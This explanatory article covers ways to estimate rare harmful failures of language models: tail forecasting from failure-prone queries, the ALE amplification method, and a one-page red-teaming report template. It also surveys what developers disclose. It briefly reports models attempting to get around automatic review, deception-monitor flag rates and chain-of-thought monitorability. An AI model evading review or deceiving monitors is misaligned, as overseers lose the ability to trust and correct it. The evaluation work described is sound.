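*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* extrapolates from the most failure-prone queries in a test. Many of its experiments read each query's probability p of one specific harmful answer directly from the model instead of drawing thousands of samples. The method then converts each p to a score, −log(−log p). Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to the number of queries expected in use.

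Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 misuse queries, made from 900 queries, were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all test sizes in the main misuse experiment, 72% of forecasts were that close, and 34% were too low. A factor of ten is a wide margin, but a count of zero gives no estimate of the worst query. The forecasts depend on only ten queries. The method also assumes that queries in use come from the same source as those in the test, so it doesn't cover attackers who adapt.

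Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, make the failure more common, measure it there, and calculate back. They need two versions of a model, one from before safety training and one from after it (or an earlier and a later stage of that training). The method has three steps:

1. At each word, compare the probabilities that the two versions give to every possible next word. The difference shows how the training changed the model. Reversing that change, and continuing past the earlier version, produces an artificial model that fails often.
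2. Run the artificial model at several strengths, without judging any outputs, to find a strength at which failures should be common but not almost universal.
3. Judge about 1,000 outputs at that strength. Their failure rate gives one point on a graph of the log failure rate against strength. The word probabilities in the failed outputs give the slope at that point, and a straight line leads back to the two real models.

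If α is the chosen strength, P the failure rate there, s the slope and β the strength that corresponds to a real model, the estimate is

$$\hat P(\beta) = P\,e^{s(\beta-\alpha)}.$$

In the main example, a model has to compare two secret codes without the comparison time revealing information. At the chosen strength, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed. Across 41 targets, with failure rates down to a few in 100,000, 37 estimates were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. Counting failures that rare can take hundreds of thousands of judged outputs. The worst errors included one estimate five times too high and another about eight times too low.

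Reichherzer and colleagues tested the method only on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with fixed prompts and short pieces of code. The method also needs the word probabilities of both versions, which outside testers of a commercial model seldom have. It measures how often a given prompt causes a failure, so it can't find a dangerous prompt that nobody has thought of.

A laboratory could still use such an estimate in place of an expert's opinion. If the estimate is 0.5%, and about one in ten such estimates is wrong by more than a factor of three in either direction, the rate is below 1.5% with a probability of roughly 95%. Beta(1,199) gives the same probability, but here it is based on a record of 41 checks. For a large model that guards a password, the laboratory would first have to show that the record applies.

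### A one-page report

Readers need enough detail to redo the calculation with their own prior. Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for each kind of harm. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a count is not enough because the testers' backgrounds, their instructions, the number of attack rounds and the model's access to tools can change the outcome.

Srivastava (2026), in *R-BED*, adds that evidence should name the exact configuration tested and carry an expiry date, and that nobody should treat an unresolved question as a sign of safety. R-BED is a proposed procedure for approving AI systems. Srivastava says no one has yet tested whether it improves decisions, but these two rules take little effort to follow.

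The form below shortens these proposals to one page and adds the prior. Its entries describe the clean version of the running example, in which the model may be released only if there is at most a 5% probability that its failure rate is above 1%.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Model version, instructions, tools, filters, randomness setting, test dates |
| Failure | A stranger receives the password or enough to reconstruct it |
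| Trial | One fresh scripted session of at most 20 messages |
| Testers and scripts | Who tested, how they drew the scripts, how many families |
| Judge | Two readers per transcript; planted failures caught and missed |
| Stopping rule | 30 sessions, fixed in advance |
| Result | 0 failures in 30; all crashes and abandoned tests listed |
| Prior | Beta(1,199), worth 200 trials; the expert's name, employer, evidence and date |
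| With expert prior | Mean 0.43%, upper bound 1.3% |
| With uniform prior | Mean 3.1%, upper bound 9.2% |
| Prior check | No conflict, but a clean test could not have shown one |
| Release rule | Not met: probability 10% with expert prior, 73% with uniform prior |
| Clean sessions still needed | 70 with expert prior, 268 with uniform prior |
| Claim | For scripted attacks from this list, the rate is probably below 9.2% |
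| Not tested | Adaptive campaigns, other kinds of input, later versions |
| Expiry | At the next change to the model or its filters, or on a stated date |

The claim uses the uniform prior because outsiders cannot check the expert. If publishing the scripts would help attackers, the laboratory can give the scripts to an independent evaluator and publish the rest.

### What developers publish now

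Few public documents come close to this form. The nine that Kaur reviewed came from developers that publish results, but many developers publish none. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports on an index of 30 AI agents, mostly from the US and China. Developers disclosed no internal safety results for 25 of them and no data from outside testing for 23. Only four had a safety document written for the agent itself.

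The leading laboratories publish much more, but their results are hard to compare. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) audits what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI disclose about whether a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's written reasoning. All three now report results, and OpenAI disclosed a notable decline for GPT-6 Astra. But Anthropic defines and measures some of the main concepts differently, so readers can't directly compare its scores with the others'.

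Zero results have a similar problem when the number of samples is missing. Reichherzer and colleagues note that OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model tried to get around an automatic review in 0.0% of samples, and states that it made no such attempt. By the rule of three, the upper bound on the true rate would be about 1% with 300 samples but 0.01% with 30,000. An earlier OpenAI card, for the o1 model, gave both the rate and the number of prompts, reporting that a deception monitor flagged 0.17% of responses to 100,000 synthetic prompts.

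Part of the reason may be that developers don't always intend red-teaming as measurement. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that Anthropic has called it a "qualitative approach" that can lead to automated, quantitative tests. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most AI regulations and frameworks also lack guidance on rigorous reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers a checklist for tests of chemical and biological dangers, which covers how many questions a test contains, how the testers scored them and how they drew out the model's abilities. Its creators wanted it to be easy to apply because the teams that report on these tests often work under intense time pressure.
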